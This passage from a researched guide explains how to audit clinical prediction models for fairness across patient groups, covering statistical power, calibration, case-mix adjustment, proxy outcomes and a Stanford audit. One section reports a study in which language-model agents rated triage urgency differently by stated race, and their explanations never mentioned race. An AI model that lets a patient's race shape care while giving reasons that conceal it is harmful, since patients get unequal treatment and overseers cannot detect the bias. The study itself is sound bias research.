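A test that finds no significant gap may mean that the groups are equal, or that there were too few cases to tell. The minimum detectable gap helps to distinguish the two. It is the smallest true gap that a test would find 80% of the time:

minimum detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of cases in the smallest group and p is a typical value of the measure. With p at 30%, the smallest detectable gap is 18 points for 100 cases and 57 points for 10. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 1,300 cases in each group, or about 40,000 stays per group at the Boston rate of sepsis.

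*KAISEN* illustrates the problem using only synthetic patients. It covered 16 disease tasks, with built-in differences between groups, and compared the groups on 15 attributes. It measured each gap as the larger of the differences in sensitivity and false positive rate. The gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not statistically significant for any disease, but the smallest age group had about 30 cases, so only gaps of at least 33 points were detectable. The gap between people with and without secure access to food averaged 19 points and was significant for all 16 diseases, with 123 cases in the smaller group. The gap between racial groups was larger, at 27 points, but was significant for only 11 diseases because the smallest group had about 9 cases.

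The largest gap, 70 points, was between combinations of race and insurance. This may partly reflect compounded disadvantage, which is the paper's interpretation. But there were 14 combinations, and the smallest had 3 cases, so its sensitivity could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. With so many groups and so few cases, chance alone would produce a very large gap, and no one tested whether the observed gap was larger than that. The formula for the detectable gap is also only a rough guide. The gap by disability was 10 points, well below its detectable gap of 17, but it was significant for every disease, probably because the tests pooled three simulated sets of patients.

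Another KAISEN test shows that an audit can fail because it was given the wrong inputs, with no sign of this in the output. One step tries to identify the cause of a gap by changing the inputs that might carry information about group membership. With the right inputs, it gave the correct diagnosis in all 144 cases. The researchers also ran it 48 times with unrelated inputs, building a material disparity into every run. It reported no material disparity in 36 of those runs and attributed the disparity to faulty outcome labels in the other 12. The paper recommends printing the inputs, the number of cases and the detectable gap next to every result.

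### Testing against a margin

Ordinary significance tests ask whether a gap is exactly zero, which is rarely what a clinic needs to know. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) points out that in very large datasets this test flags trivial gaps, while in small ones it misses serious ones. The paper, which concerns pricing models, recommends an equivalence test instead. The auditor sets a margin in advance, say 10 points, and the model passes only if the entire confidence interval of the gap lies between −10 and +10. (For a 5% test, the convention is to use a 90% interval.)

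The Boston alert would not pass on sensitivity. Its gap between White and Black patients was 3.4 points, but even counting only the sampling error from the 77 cases among Black patients, the 90% interval runs from about −6 to 13 points. The data are consistent with similar performance but don't establish it to within 10 points. Adisa's readmission model would pass for Black and White patients. Its gap in missed readmissions is close to zero, and if 18% of each group were readmitted, the 90% interval would extend only about 2 points either side.

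Tang and colleagues reverse the burden of proof. Their certification test assumes that the gap is within the tolerance and finds a violation only if the lower end of the interval is above the tolerance. In the worked example, the 30-point gap has a lower limit of about 19, so it would violate a 10-point tolerance. With 10 cases per group, it would not. A small group would have too few cases for a hospital to prove that its model is fair enough or for a critic to prove that it isn't, so the verdict would depend on the choice of test.

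Allowing an inconclusive result is more honest. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) does this for changes in a gap when a hospital updates a model. An interval entirely beyond the margin counts as an increase or a reduction, an interval entirely inside it counts as no important change, and anything else is inconclusive. The same rule works for a single gap. *Same Model, Different People*, which ran identical models with different numerical settings such as lower-precision arithmetic, supports treating borderline cases separately. In one set of comparisons, 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval contained the 5-point limit changed, compared with none of the 43 whose interval excluded it.

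An inconclusive result for a small group is a reason to collect more cases. Sutariya and Petersen built a test set by sampling up to 35 radiographs with each finding from each of five racial groups, so that the larger groups would not dominate. This makes precision more even across groups, but it changes the prevalence of the findings, so positive predictive values from such a set don't apply to the clinic. Even with 35 cases per group, an audit can reliably detect only gaps of about 31 percentage points or more. Hospitals with few patients in a group will usually need several years of records or data from other hospitals. If they pool data, they should calculate the gap within each hospital before averaging.

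## What a difference between groups does and does not show

An auditor who has ruled out chance knows that a gap is real, but not what caused it. A gap can remain even when every score is as accurate as the available information allows, and a model can harm one group without showing a gap.

### Correct scores, unequal errors

We can add a group D to the worked example. Like group A, it has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the outcome, and every score in both groups is correct. Both groups have the same four risk bands, but group D has more patients in the middle two.

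| Score | Group A: patients (outcomes) | Group D: patients (outcomes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 460 (10) | 184 (4) |
| 7% | 290 (20) | 551 (38) |
| 18% | 165 (30) | 231 (42) |
| 47% | 85 (40) | 34 (16) |

Group D does worse on every measure at the 10% threshold, and on AUROC:

| | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70% | 58% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 23% |
| Positive predictive value | 28% | 22% |
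| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 | 50 | 35 |

The difference arises because Group D has fewer patients whose risk is clearly high or clearly low. The incompatibility theorems don't explain it, because they concern groups with different prevalence, and prevalence is 10% in both groups here.

Group B's net benefit is also 35, but correcting its scores would raise it to 50. Group D's scores are already correct, so its net benefit would rise only if the model had better information about patients in that group.

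### Four ways groups can differ

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked out which gaps between groups an auditor should expect from an ideal model, one that gives each patient the true probability of the outcome given the predictors. These gaps depend on how the groups differ. In some problems the predictors come before the outcome, as high blood pressure comes before a stroke. In others the outcome produces the predictors, as pneumonia produces a shadow on a radiograph. Each kind has two simple forms. The last three columns of the table apply to an ideal model that doesn't use group as a predictor.

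| Setting | How the groups differ | Equal calibration? | Equal error rates? | The gap disappears after adjusting for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | One group is older, say, but people with the same predictors have the same risk | Yes | Not in general | The predictors |
| Outcome shift | The predictors are alike, but an unrecorded cause makes the risk higher in one group | Not in general | Not in general | Neither predictors nor outcome |
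| Label shift | The disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both | Not in general | Yes | The outcome |
| Presentation shift | The disease is equally common but looks different | Not in general | Not in general | Neither predictors nor outcome |

Under label shift, sick patients have the same distribution of symptoms in both groups, so they get the same distribution of scores, and sensitivity is equal at any threshold. Specificity is also equal, because the same is true of healthy patients. But a given score corresponds to a higher risk in the group where the disease is more common, so calibration differs.

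Group D is a case of covariate shift. Its patients have the same risk as group A's patients with the same score, so calibration is equal, but the different mix of patients changes the error rates.

An ideal model that also uses group as a predictor is equally calibrated across groups in all four settings, but its error rates may still differ between groups in any of them. Leaving group out makes little difference if the other predictors already reveal it. When groups differ in several ways at once, an ideal model that leaves group out is not guaranteed to have equal calibration or equal error rates.

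### Adjusting for case mix

Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted evaluation to check how much of a gap comes from the mix of patients:

1. Choose what to adjust for, such as the predictors, the outcome or the score.
2. For every patient in the whole population, estimate the probability of belonging to the group, given that variable, and use it as the patient's weight.
3. Calculate the measure over the whole population with these weights.
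4. Subtract the result from the group's ordinary value.

If the difference is near zero, the mix of patients accounts for the gap.

The arithmetic is easiest to see by weighting group A alone to match group D. The weights for the four bands, from lowest to highest, are 0.4, 1.9, 1.4 and 0.4, which is the number of group D's patients in each band divided by the number of group A's. The weighted patients from group A include 100 with the outcome, of whom the model flags 30 × 1.4 + 40 × 0.4 = 58. Sensitivity is 58%, the same as in group D, so the gap is gone. Weighting group A to match group B's mix of true risk changes nothing, because the mixes are already identical, and the 30-point gap remains. (Pfohl and colleagues weight the whole population because dividing by small numbers, as here, can give a few unusual patients enormous weights.)

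The simulations of the method used 50,000 people for training and 20,000 for testing in each setting. Adjustment generally removed the gaps where the theory predicted it would. Adding group as a predictor lowered prediction error in every setting except covariate shift and one where the predictors already revealed the group. Net benefit reliably improved, but sensitivity and specificity did not, because one often rose while the other fell. An auditor who looked only at sensitivity could therefore mistake an improved model for a worse one.

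Pfohl and colleagues also used Californian census records for two non-clinical tasks: predicting who earned over $50,000 and who had public health insurance. For income, the recorded characteristics explained much of the difference in performance between racial and ethnic groups. For insurance, they generally did not, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. Nobody knows the true causal structure of these data, so the results show that the method can separate two kinds of gap but can't confirm that it classified them correctly.

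A serious weakness of this method is that it can hide a model's errors. Suppose a bad model scores everyone in the third band at 7% instead of 18%, in every group. At the 10% threshold, it catches 40 of the 100 cases in group A but only 16 in group D. Weighting group A to match group D's mix of bands lowers group A's figure to 16 too, so the mix appears to account for the whole gap, even though a better model would catch 58 of group D's cases. Comparing the groups at equal scores would reveal little, because about 11% of group A's patients and 10% of group D's patients with a score of 7% have the outcome. Only comparing predicted with observed risk reveals the error. Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting adjusted results alongside the ordinary ones, and this example is a good reason not to report the adjusted results alone.

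### Hospitals, ages and X-ray views

Adjustment matters most when groups receive care in different places. Suppose a model's false positive rate is 10% for everyone at one hospital and 30% for everyone at another. If three-quarters of one group and a quarter of the other attend the second hospital, the pooled rates are 25% and 15%. The groups' overall rates differ by 10 points even though their rates are the same within each hospital.

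To avoid this, Lotfinia and colleagues compared their chest radiograph models within each hospital and age band. The way the radiograph was taken can also confound a comparison. Staff often X-ray very ill patients in bed, with the beam passing from front to back, and patients who can stand with the beam passing from back to front. Lotfinia and colleagues report that Lotter narrowed a racial gap in underdiagnosis by choosing a separate threshold for each view.

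A confounded gap still matters. In the two-hospital example, patients in the first group still get 10 more false alarms per 100 healthy people. Adjusting for hospital shows that what needs to change is how the model works at the second hospital, not how it handles the group. If patients go to that hospital because better ones are harder for them to reach, the adjusted results also leave out part of the inequality.

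### When cost stands in for need

Every check so far assumes that the recorded outcome is the one that matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed how badly this assumption can fail. The paper examined a commercial system of a type that scores about 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates. Hospitals used it to choose patients for a programme with extra nurses and appointments. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile.

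The system predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the following year, from insurance claims that did not include race. The researchers had the scores, costs and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. The system was well calibrated for cost, so it would have passed an audit that used cost as the outcome. Among patients with a median score, care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

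The result was very different when the score was compared with patients' health. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score. This happened because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a score that predicted cost accurately underestimated how sick Black patients were relative to White patients.

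Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of automatically enrolled patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the number of chronic conditions as a measure of need, which is rough but much closer to the programme's purpose than cost. The count relies on recorded diagnoses, so if doctors missed more illness in Black patients, the true disparity was larger than measured.

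They then trained three new models on the same predictors, changing only the outcome. The figures are for the 3% of patients with the highest scores in each model:

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share who are Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
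| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differed modestly in how well they found costly or sick patients, but the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group nearly doubled from one model to another. Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

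The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Working with the researchers, it tried predicting a combination of health and cost, without adding a fairness penalty or changing the threshold. This cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

### Missing diagnoses

Using a health outcome doesn't solve the problem if doctors record it less often in one group. Suppose the clinic's records contain only 37 of group B's 100 cases, spread over the risk bands as the model's scores predict. An auditor using these records would find the scores for group B well calibrated. Sensitivity would be 41%, still far below group A's 70%, but correct scores would produce the same gap in a group at lower risk. The auditor would wrongly attribute the gap to case mix, which is the correct explanation for group D, and the model would continue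 to miss 60 of group B's 100 real cases.

This problem is central to the dispute over underdiagnosis in chest radiographs. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public datasets totalling 707,626 images. In the Boston data, the models more often labelled sick patients "no finding" in some groups, such as women and Black patients, but less often labelled healthy people in those groups as sick. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence of selective underdiagnosis, since random noise would increase both kinds of error.

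Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that a shared threshold produces the same pattern whenever groups differ in age or prevalence. In the Stanford data, 7% to 9% of White, Asian and Black women over 40 were labelled "no finding", compared with 14% to 21% of those under 40. A model would therefore tend to give the younger women higher "no finding" scores, and more of those who were sick would cross the threshold and be declared healthy. Developers can deal with this by reweighting the training data or adjusting thresholds.

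Underdiagnosis by doctors is harder to fix, because similar images have different labels in different groups. Bernhardt and colleagues think relabelling the images may be the only remedy. This underdiagnosis also undermines the test, because Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each dataset at random, so the test labels would contain the same kinds of mistakes as the training labels.

Suppose a group has 100 sick patients among 1,000, and doctors recorded 40 of the sick as healthy. A model that reproduced the doctors' judgments might flag 42 of the 60 recorded cases, none of the other 40, and 180 healthy patients. Measured against the records, its sensitivity is 70% and its false positive rate 19%, almost identical to group A's 70% and 20%, but its true sensitivity is only 42%. A fairer model might flag 70 of the 100 sick patients, including 28 whom the doctors had missed, and the same 180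 healthy patients. Its measured sensitivity would still be 70%, because the 28 would count as false alarms, and its measured false positive rate would be 22%.

So the biased model shows almost no gap, while the fairer one shows a small gap. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that reading the observed gaps as underdiagnosis requires assuming that the test labels are largely correct in every group. But in that case the training labels are largely correct too, so the models can't have learned underdiagnosis from them.

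That argument counts against one explanation of the gaps, but it doesn't show that the models are safe, and Bernhardt and colleagues say they aren't claiming the models are fair. Even with correct labels, a model could harm patients by missing more disease in one group, either because it saw few such patients in training or because a shared threshold suits that group badly. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had warned that their labels came from clinical records and might already contain bias. They also reported that, among patients the models declared healthy, the share who were ill followed a different pattern, which favoured women over men and the young over the old.

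The labels are a further complication because software extracted them from radiologists' reports. Its F1 score for "no finding" in the Stanford data was only 0.76 against radiologists' own annotations, and nobody had checked whether it was equally accurate in every group. Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) made a separate criticism in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*. The same measure of underdiagnosis is still in use. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a difference of about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40, although the share of clear radiographs is likely to differ a great deal between these groups.

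### Patients missing from the data

Some patients never enter the dataset, perhaps because they couldn't get an appointment or a test. Pfohl and colleagues simulated a dataset that included 80% of the people without the outcome from each group, but 50% of those with the outcome from one group and 25% from the other.

If these rates applied to two groups of 1,000 patients, each with a true prevalence of 10%, the first group's data would contain 50 people with the outcome and 720 without, an apparent prevalence of 6.5%. The second group's would contain 25 and 720, an apparent prevalence of 3.4%. A model trained on these data could be perfectly calibrated for both groups in every test that used the same data, but in the clinic it would underestimate average risk by a factor of 1.5 in the first group and 3 in the second.

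Some kinds of selection do less damage than this. If inclusion depends only on a patient's group and recorded predictors, an ideal model that uses both still gives the right risks for everyone. If it depends only on the outcome, the scores are wrong, but equally wrong in every group. If it depends on both outcome and group, as in the simulation, equal calibration in the data does not guarantee equal calibration in the clinic. An auditor can't tell from the data which case applies, and so needs outside evidence, such as the prevalence in a survey that reached people whether or not they sought care.

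### Changing one word in a patient's record

Comparing group averages means comparing different people. A more direct test is to change only the recorded attribute for one patient and check whether the decision changes. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) applies this test to language models that decide how urgently an emergency patient needs care.

Wang and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 120 real cases from a Boston emergency department, each in five versions. One version gave no race, and the others differed from it only by adding the word White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Five copies of the same language model assessed each case separately, then revised their answers over two rounds after seeing some or all of the other copies' answers. A final step combined the five answers into one triage level, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They tried five families of models, each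 with four patterns of communication between the copies, and ran each of the 20 combinations three times.

Before any discussion, the Black and White versions got different triage levels in 6% to 11% of comparisons. In every model family, the Black version was rated more urgent in most of those cases, from 71% for Phi-4 to 90% for Llama. The teams' final decisions also rated the Black version as more urgent on average in all 20 combinations, but only by 0.02 to 0.07 of a level. All 20 results come from the same 120 cases, so they are much weaker evidence than 20 separate studies, and Wang and colleagues ran no significance tests.

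An audit of accuracy would have found almost no difference between the Black and White versions. For the 60 cases with a reference triage level, the teams were off by 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average, and the error for the two versions never differed by more than 0.044. The average gap in urgency also understates how often the stated race changed the decision. In one set of Mistral runs, the decision changed in 41 of about 360 comparisons. The Black version was rated more urgent in 25 and the White version in 16. These differences largely cancelled out, so the average gap was only 0.025.

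Wang and colleagues call this "disparity laundering" because each decision looks reasonable by itself and no step in the system compares the versions. In one case, the system assigned a 47-year-old man with a fever after a recent procedure level 3 when he was described as White and level 2 when he was described as Black. Two of the five copies had initially given the Black version level 3 as well, but changed their answers after seeing those of the other copies. Reading the models' explanations wouldn't have revealed the problem, since in a rerun with two of the model families, none of the 1,983 explanations behind the diverging decisions mentioned race.

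Telling the final step to ignore race, or removing race from the text it received, changed the gap by at most about 0.02 because the earlier answers already reflected race. Telling every copy to set aside stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Removing race from the text before any copy received it, or averaging the decisions for the different versions, eliminated the gap by design and had little effect on accuracy.

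Wang and colleagues favour giving each copy a different version of the patient. When every copy was given all the others' answers, the gap between the copies given the Black and White versions shrank by 67% to 94%. When each copy was given only the previous one's answer, the gap widened in three of the five families. These figures measure disagreement between copies, so they aren't directly comparable with the gaps in final decisions. Removing race from the text is simpler for an emergency department that can do it.

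It is less clear whether the original gap harmed anyone. The models underestimated urgency more often than they overestimated it, so the extra urgency for Black patients sometimes brought them closer to the reference level. Wang and colleagues respond that care should not depend on a label, and that extra urgency for one group takes staff and beds from others.

Swapping labels detects only the effect of the label itself, so a model that responds to a postcode or a first language instead can pass. The cost-prediction system didn't use race, so changing a patient's recorded race would have left every score the same. Yet Black patients at the enrolment cut-off had a quarter more chronic illness than White patients with the same score.

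## Choosing the measures and carrying out the audit

As the cost-prediction system showed, an auditor has to decide whether to trust the recorded outcome before choosing any measure. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) begin with the same question when they sort proposed fairness metrics in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*.

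Their review, now published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, covers literature from 2014 to 2024. They screened 820 records, followed up references, and included 42 publications containing 63 metrics. (The 2025 preprint had 62 metrics from 41 publications.) Twenty of the publications came from AI research and 14 from biomedical research. Only 19 of the metrics were designed for health care.

### Sixty-three metrics, three recommendations

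An auditor who doubts the recorded outcomes can use metrics that compare only the model's output in each group, such as its flag rate. Fifteen of the review's 63 metrics are of this kind. The other 48 compare performance, 22 using the score and 26 using the flag, and the review divides them further by the kind of performance they measure.

| What the metric compares between groups | Metrics | Rating by Matos and colleagues |
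|---|---|---|
| Average scores or flag rates, ignoring outcomes | 15 | Simple versions: use with caution. Flag rates among patients alike on a legitimate factor, such as other illnesses: recommended, with conditions. Most of the rest: inadvisable |
| Ranking | 12 | AUROC: recommended alongside a calibration metric. The rest: inadvisable |
| Calibration, as one number | 5 | Use with caution, with a calibration plot for each group |
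| Overall closeness of scores to outcomes, such as the Brier score | 5 | Use with caution |
| Error rates | 18 | Use with caution, in pairs. Inadvisable when merged into one number, as in equalized odds |
| Summaries of all errors, such as accuracy and F1 | 7 | Inadvisable |
| Clinical benefit | 1 | Subgroup net benefit: recommended if there is a clear clinical rationale |

Matos and colleagues recommend only three metrics, each with a condition. Their cautious rating for calibration applies to metrics that reduce the calibration curve to one number. They want the curve itself for every group.

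The ratings are the judgement of nine researchers, who ran no simulations and say that others should test their advice on data. Many of the ratings also rest on the earlier review of performance measures by Van Calster, Collins and others. Van Calster and Collins co-wrote both reviews, so the agreement between the two is weaker support than it seems.

Matos and colleagues give one doubtful example, suggesting that a metric that ignores outcomes might have caught the bias in the cost-prediction system earlier. Black patients were about 12% of the patients whom Obermeyer and colleagues studied and 17.7% of those above the cut-off for automatic enrolment. A plain comparison of flag rates would have shown the system selecting Black patients about one and a half times as often as White patients, which looks like the opposite of the real problem. The review recommends the conditional version of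 the metric, which would have revealed the bias by comparing flag rates among patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

### Should an audit use thresholds at all?

More than half of the metrics (33 of 63) depend on a decision threshold. Matos and colleagues attribute this partly to convenience and object that researchers often choose the threshold arbitrarily. One study they describe tested intensive-care models at a 50% threshold for demonstration, and another used the threshold with the highest average of sensitivity and specificity. In the preprint, they went further and asked researchers to prioritize threshold-free metrics when validating a model.

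The opposing view is that a model helps or harms patients only through the decisions made at the threshold in use. Someone whose score falls just below it gets no scan, however well the model ranks patients in general. The chest radiograph models support this view, because their significant race gaps appeared at the threshold and not in AUROC.

The objection that thresholds are arbitrary is a good one against 50%, the Youden index and the threshold with the best F1, because nobody chose those for a clinical reason. It is weak against the 3% and 5% thresholds in the cholesterol guideline, or against a range that clinicians agreed on before seeing any results. Matos and colleagues partly accept this. They consider error rates at a guideline threshold informative, as long as the auditor reports them in pairs and draws no conclusions about other thresholds.

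The argument from harm is limited too, because error rates at today's threshold describe one hospital's current setting. A developer who sells a model to many hospitals can't know which threshold each will choose. Calibration and AUROC are more useful when the threshold changes, though each hospital still has to check the model at the threshold it picks. When a family doctor tells a patient their ten-year risk, there is no threshold, and calibration matters most.

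In the worked example, an auditor needs Group B's calibration curve to see what went wrong and the error rates to see how many cases were missed as a result.

### Parity or a minimum standard

Most of the 63 metrics measure parity between groups. Matos and colleagues prefer to check whether the model reaches a minimum acceptable performance in every group. They point out that performance naturally varies between groups, and that equal gaps can have unequal consequences. A gap between AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.90 may matter less than one between 0.60 and 0.70, since a model with an AUROC of 0.60 ranks patients only a little better than chance. A minimum also gives developers no reason to close a gap by making the model worse for the better-served group.

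Gaps between groups still deserve attention when every group clears the minimum. Matos and colleagues warn that the group that benefits least at the start may be the first to lose out as a model ages, a problem researchers call "fairness drift". They cite models that predicted surgical complications among US veterans, built on 2013 data and followed for ten years. For pneumonia, the gap in accuracy between Black and White patients widened. This evidence is weak because accuracy is one of the measures they advise against, and it could change if pneumonia became more or less common.

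Whether a group meets a minimum depends on the value chosen for it. If the clinic in the worked example requires a sensitivity of 60% at the 10% threshold, group A passes with 70% and group B fails with 40%. Group D also fails, with 58%, although its scores are correct. If the clinic requires only 35%, every group passes and the correctable error in group B goes unnoticed.

Net benefit provides a minimum standard without an arbitrary cutoff. In every group, using the model should have a higher net benefit than either treating everyone or treating no one. In group B, the model meets this standard at a decision threshold of 10% but not at 20%. This test is a sensible basis for deciding whether to use a model in a group at all, while differences in performance between groups are useful for finding fixable errors.

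### A core set of four

Four items, each reported for every group, cover what the earlier comparisons needed. Here they are for groups B and D of the worked example, with group A as the standard:

| Item | Reason to include it | Group B | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration curve | Shows whether a score means the same risk in each group | Far above the diagonal | On the diagonal, like A |
| AUROC | Shows how well the model ranks patients, whatever the threshold | 0.81, like A | 0.71, against 0.81 in A |
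| Error rates and flag rate over the threshold range | Count the missed cases, false alarms and workload | Sensitivity of 40% at 10%, against 70% in A | Sensitivity of 58% at 10%, against 70% in A |
| Net benefit over the same range | Weighs both errors and compares the model with simple policies | 35 at 10%, against 50 in A | 35 at 10%, against 50 in A |

Groups B and D have the same net benefit but need different remedies, which only the first two rows show. Without those rows, a hospital might spend months collecting new data for group B when recalibrating the model would be enough.

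The flag rate belongs in the set of measures because it does not depend on outcome data. A hospital can calculate it for patients seen last week, and it remains correct even where doctors have recorded the outcome unevenly.

In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, the published version of their 2024 review, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2025) also recommend net benefit with a decision curve, plus a plot of the score distributions for patients with and without the outcome. Plotting sensitivity and the false positive rate against the threshold already gives those distributions, because the two rates are the shares of patients with and without the outcome who score at or above each threshold.

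### The decision settles which item comes first

When a guideline recommends treatment at a fixed risk, calibration near that risk comes first, as the statin models showed.

When places are scarce, the most important measures are the flag rate and sensitivity at the hospital's capacity, because a group with low scores can lose nearly all its places, as group B did.

For a sepsis alert, the most important measures are missed cases and the number of false alerts staff must handle for each true one. If a flag leads to a biopsy, unnecessary procedures matter more, so the false positive rate and positive predictive value become more important. Matos and colleagues think comparing performance across groups is justified for prostate biopsies because the biopsy result is a reliable outcome. Even there, they suggest checking whether known risk factors explain any difference in flag rates, since an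 unexplained difference could mean that some men never reached the test.

People can disagree about this order. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* calls the choice of a fairness metric a policy choice, because the trade-offs in critical-care triage differ from those in screening. Before anyone computes a result, a hospital should therefore record who chose the metric and why.

### Choosing the groups

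The law supplies a starting list, such as sex, age, race and disability. An auditor should add groups for whom there is a specific reason to expect problems, such as patients whose illness doctors tend to record late or patients on whom a measuring device works less well. Matos and colleagues count bias in medical devices among the sources of unfair predictions.

Combinations of attributes need the same kind of reasoning, so it makes sense to name a few in advance. Small groups should still appear in the results. In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) note that Indigenous people have regularly been missing from COVID-19 data, and advise reporting small groups as plain fractions, such as 2 of 22.

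### An audit from start to finish

Lu and colleagues describe an unusually complete audit at Stanford's hospital and clinics. Staff there wanted to do more advance care planning, which means talking with seriously ill patients about the care they would want near the end of life. In one survey, 70% of Californians said they would prefer to die at home, but only 30% of deaths in 2009 happened at home. A model could identify patients for whom the conversation was becoming urgent.

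The two candidate models both estimate the risk of death within about a year. Epic's End-of-Life Index is a regression model with 46 inputs and covers every adult patient. Stanford's own model has 13,189 inputs and covers only patients in hospital. The team audited Epic's model in primary care at a threshold of 15%. In cancer wards and general hospital medicine, the team audited both models, using thresholds of 45% for Epic's and 25% for Stanford's. Epic had suggested both thresholds for its model.

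#### Labels from clinicians

Waiting a year to see who died would have delayed the decision, so Lu and colleagues asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a patient died within one year, or within two years for primary care patients. An answer of "no" counted as a positive label. This "surprise question" is a rough substitute for observed deaths. They cite a meta-analysis of 16 studies in which its sensitivity for actual deaths ranged from 12% to 93%.

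In primary care, 70 of the 79 clinicians the team asked replied, with labels for 344 patients. In hospital medicine, 18 of 22 replied. Two cancer doctors, both co-authors, labelled all the patients they saw on the ward. The team then linked each label to the patient's record and risk score, and computed the results overall and by sex, ten-year age band, ethnicity and race, and the combination of ethnicity and race with sex.

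| Setting and model | Labelled cases | Flag rate | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care, Epic | 338 | 9% | 37% | 83% | 4.1 |
| Cancer wards, Epic | 150 | 21% | 27% | 88% | 3.0 |
| Cancer wards, Stanford | 114 | 75% | 89% | 82% | 1.7 |
| Hospital medicine, Epic | 305 | 11% | 20% | 76% | 2.5 |
| Hospital medicine, Stanford | 225 | 38% | 69% | 80% | 1.5 |

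Several clinicians cared most about positive predictive value, because it measures how often a colleague would agree with a flag. It was high everywhere, but relying on it alone would have hidden how many patients Epic's model missed. The last column divides the number of positive labels by the number the scores predicted. This ratio was above 1 for both models, which means they predicted fewer positives than the clinicians labeled.

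The comparison between models put Epic's at a disadvantage. The team could extract Epic's scores only once for each setting. On the cancer wards, Epic's scores were from June 2021 and the labels from August 2021 to March 2022, while Stanford's scores were current. A patient whose cancer spread that autumn would still have had an old, low score from Epic's model. One of the two cancer doctors also sometimes looked at the Stanford model's flag before answering, which favours that model.

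The audit left out net benefit, but it can be calculated from the published counts. On the cancer wards, 70% of the 150 labelled cases were positive. At the 45% threshold, Epic's model had a net benefit of 16 per 100 cases, compared with 45 for offering the conversation to everyone. At the 25% threshold, Stanford's model had 57, compared with 59 for offering it to everyone. If the labels are right and there is enough staff time, the cancer wards needed neither model. In hospital medicine, where 44% of labels were positive, both models had a higher net benefit than offering the conversation to everyone.

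#### The finding for Hispanic patients

The clearest gap was on the cancer wards, among Hispanic or Latino patients whose recorded race was "Other". Clinicians gave 22 of these 30 cases a positive label, about the same share as for everyone else. Epic's model flagged 2 of the 22, compared with 26 of the 83 positive cases among the remaining patients. Both flagged cases were among the 9 women, and the model flagged none of the 13 men. Results for sex or ethnicity alone would not have shown this difference.

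With so few cases, the evidence on sensitivity is borderline. The gap is 22 percentage points, and its 95% interval runs from about 1 to 35, before any allowance for the number of groups tested. Lu and colleagues' bootstrap interval for the 13 men ran from 0% to 0%, because resampling thirteen misses can only ever produce thirteen misses. Wilson's formula gives 0% to 23%. (Lu and colleagues say they would use an exact method next time.)

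Calibration gives stronger evidence. The average score was about 11% for these Hispanic patients and 26% for everyone else, although clinicians had given the two groups similar labels. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could have more than one cause. Epic's model also gave low scores to cancer patients under 40, and the audit didn't examine ethnicity and age together, so some of the gap could arise because the Hispanic patients were younger. The old scores could also explain some of it, if a larger share of the Hispanic patients had become ill recently.

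Lu and colleagues think the model probably underestimated the risk, rather than the clinicians overestimating it, because the labels were consistent across groups. They accept that nobody can tell without knowing who died. Their summary also reports low sensitivity for Hispanic men in the other settings, but this rests on a few missed cases. Epic's model missed one positive case in primary care and three in hospital medicine, and Stanford's missed two in hospital medicine. Among all the Hispanic patients with race "Other" in hospital medicine, Epic's scores were no further below the clinicians' labels than they were for patients in general.

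#### Effort, data and influence

The audit took an average of 115 person-hours per setting, spread over eight to ten months. Analysis took 48 of those hours, and the clinicians' answers took about 7. Lu and colleagues think they could repeat the audit in 75 hours because the code is already written.

Data problems took up much of the effort and weakened the results:

- Race and ethnicity in the records often disagree with what patients say about themselves, as an earlier study at one of Stanford's own clinics had found.
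- About a quarter of the labels in the two hospital settings had no matching Epic score or patient details, and about 45% had no match for Stanford's model.
- Two primary care doctors appeared to have had hundreds of visits on a single day, which colleagues recognized as an error in the database.
- Some patients appear more than once in the hospital data, which makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

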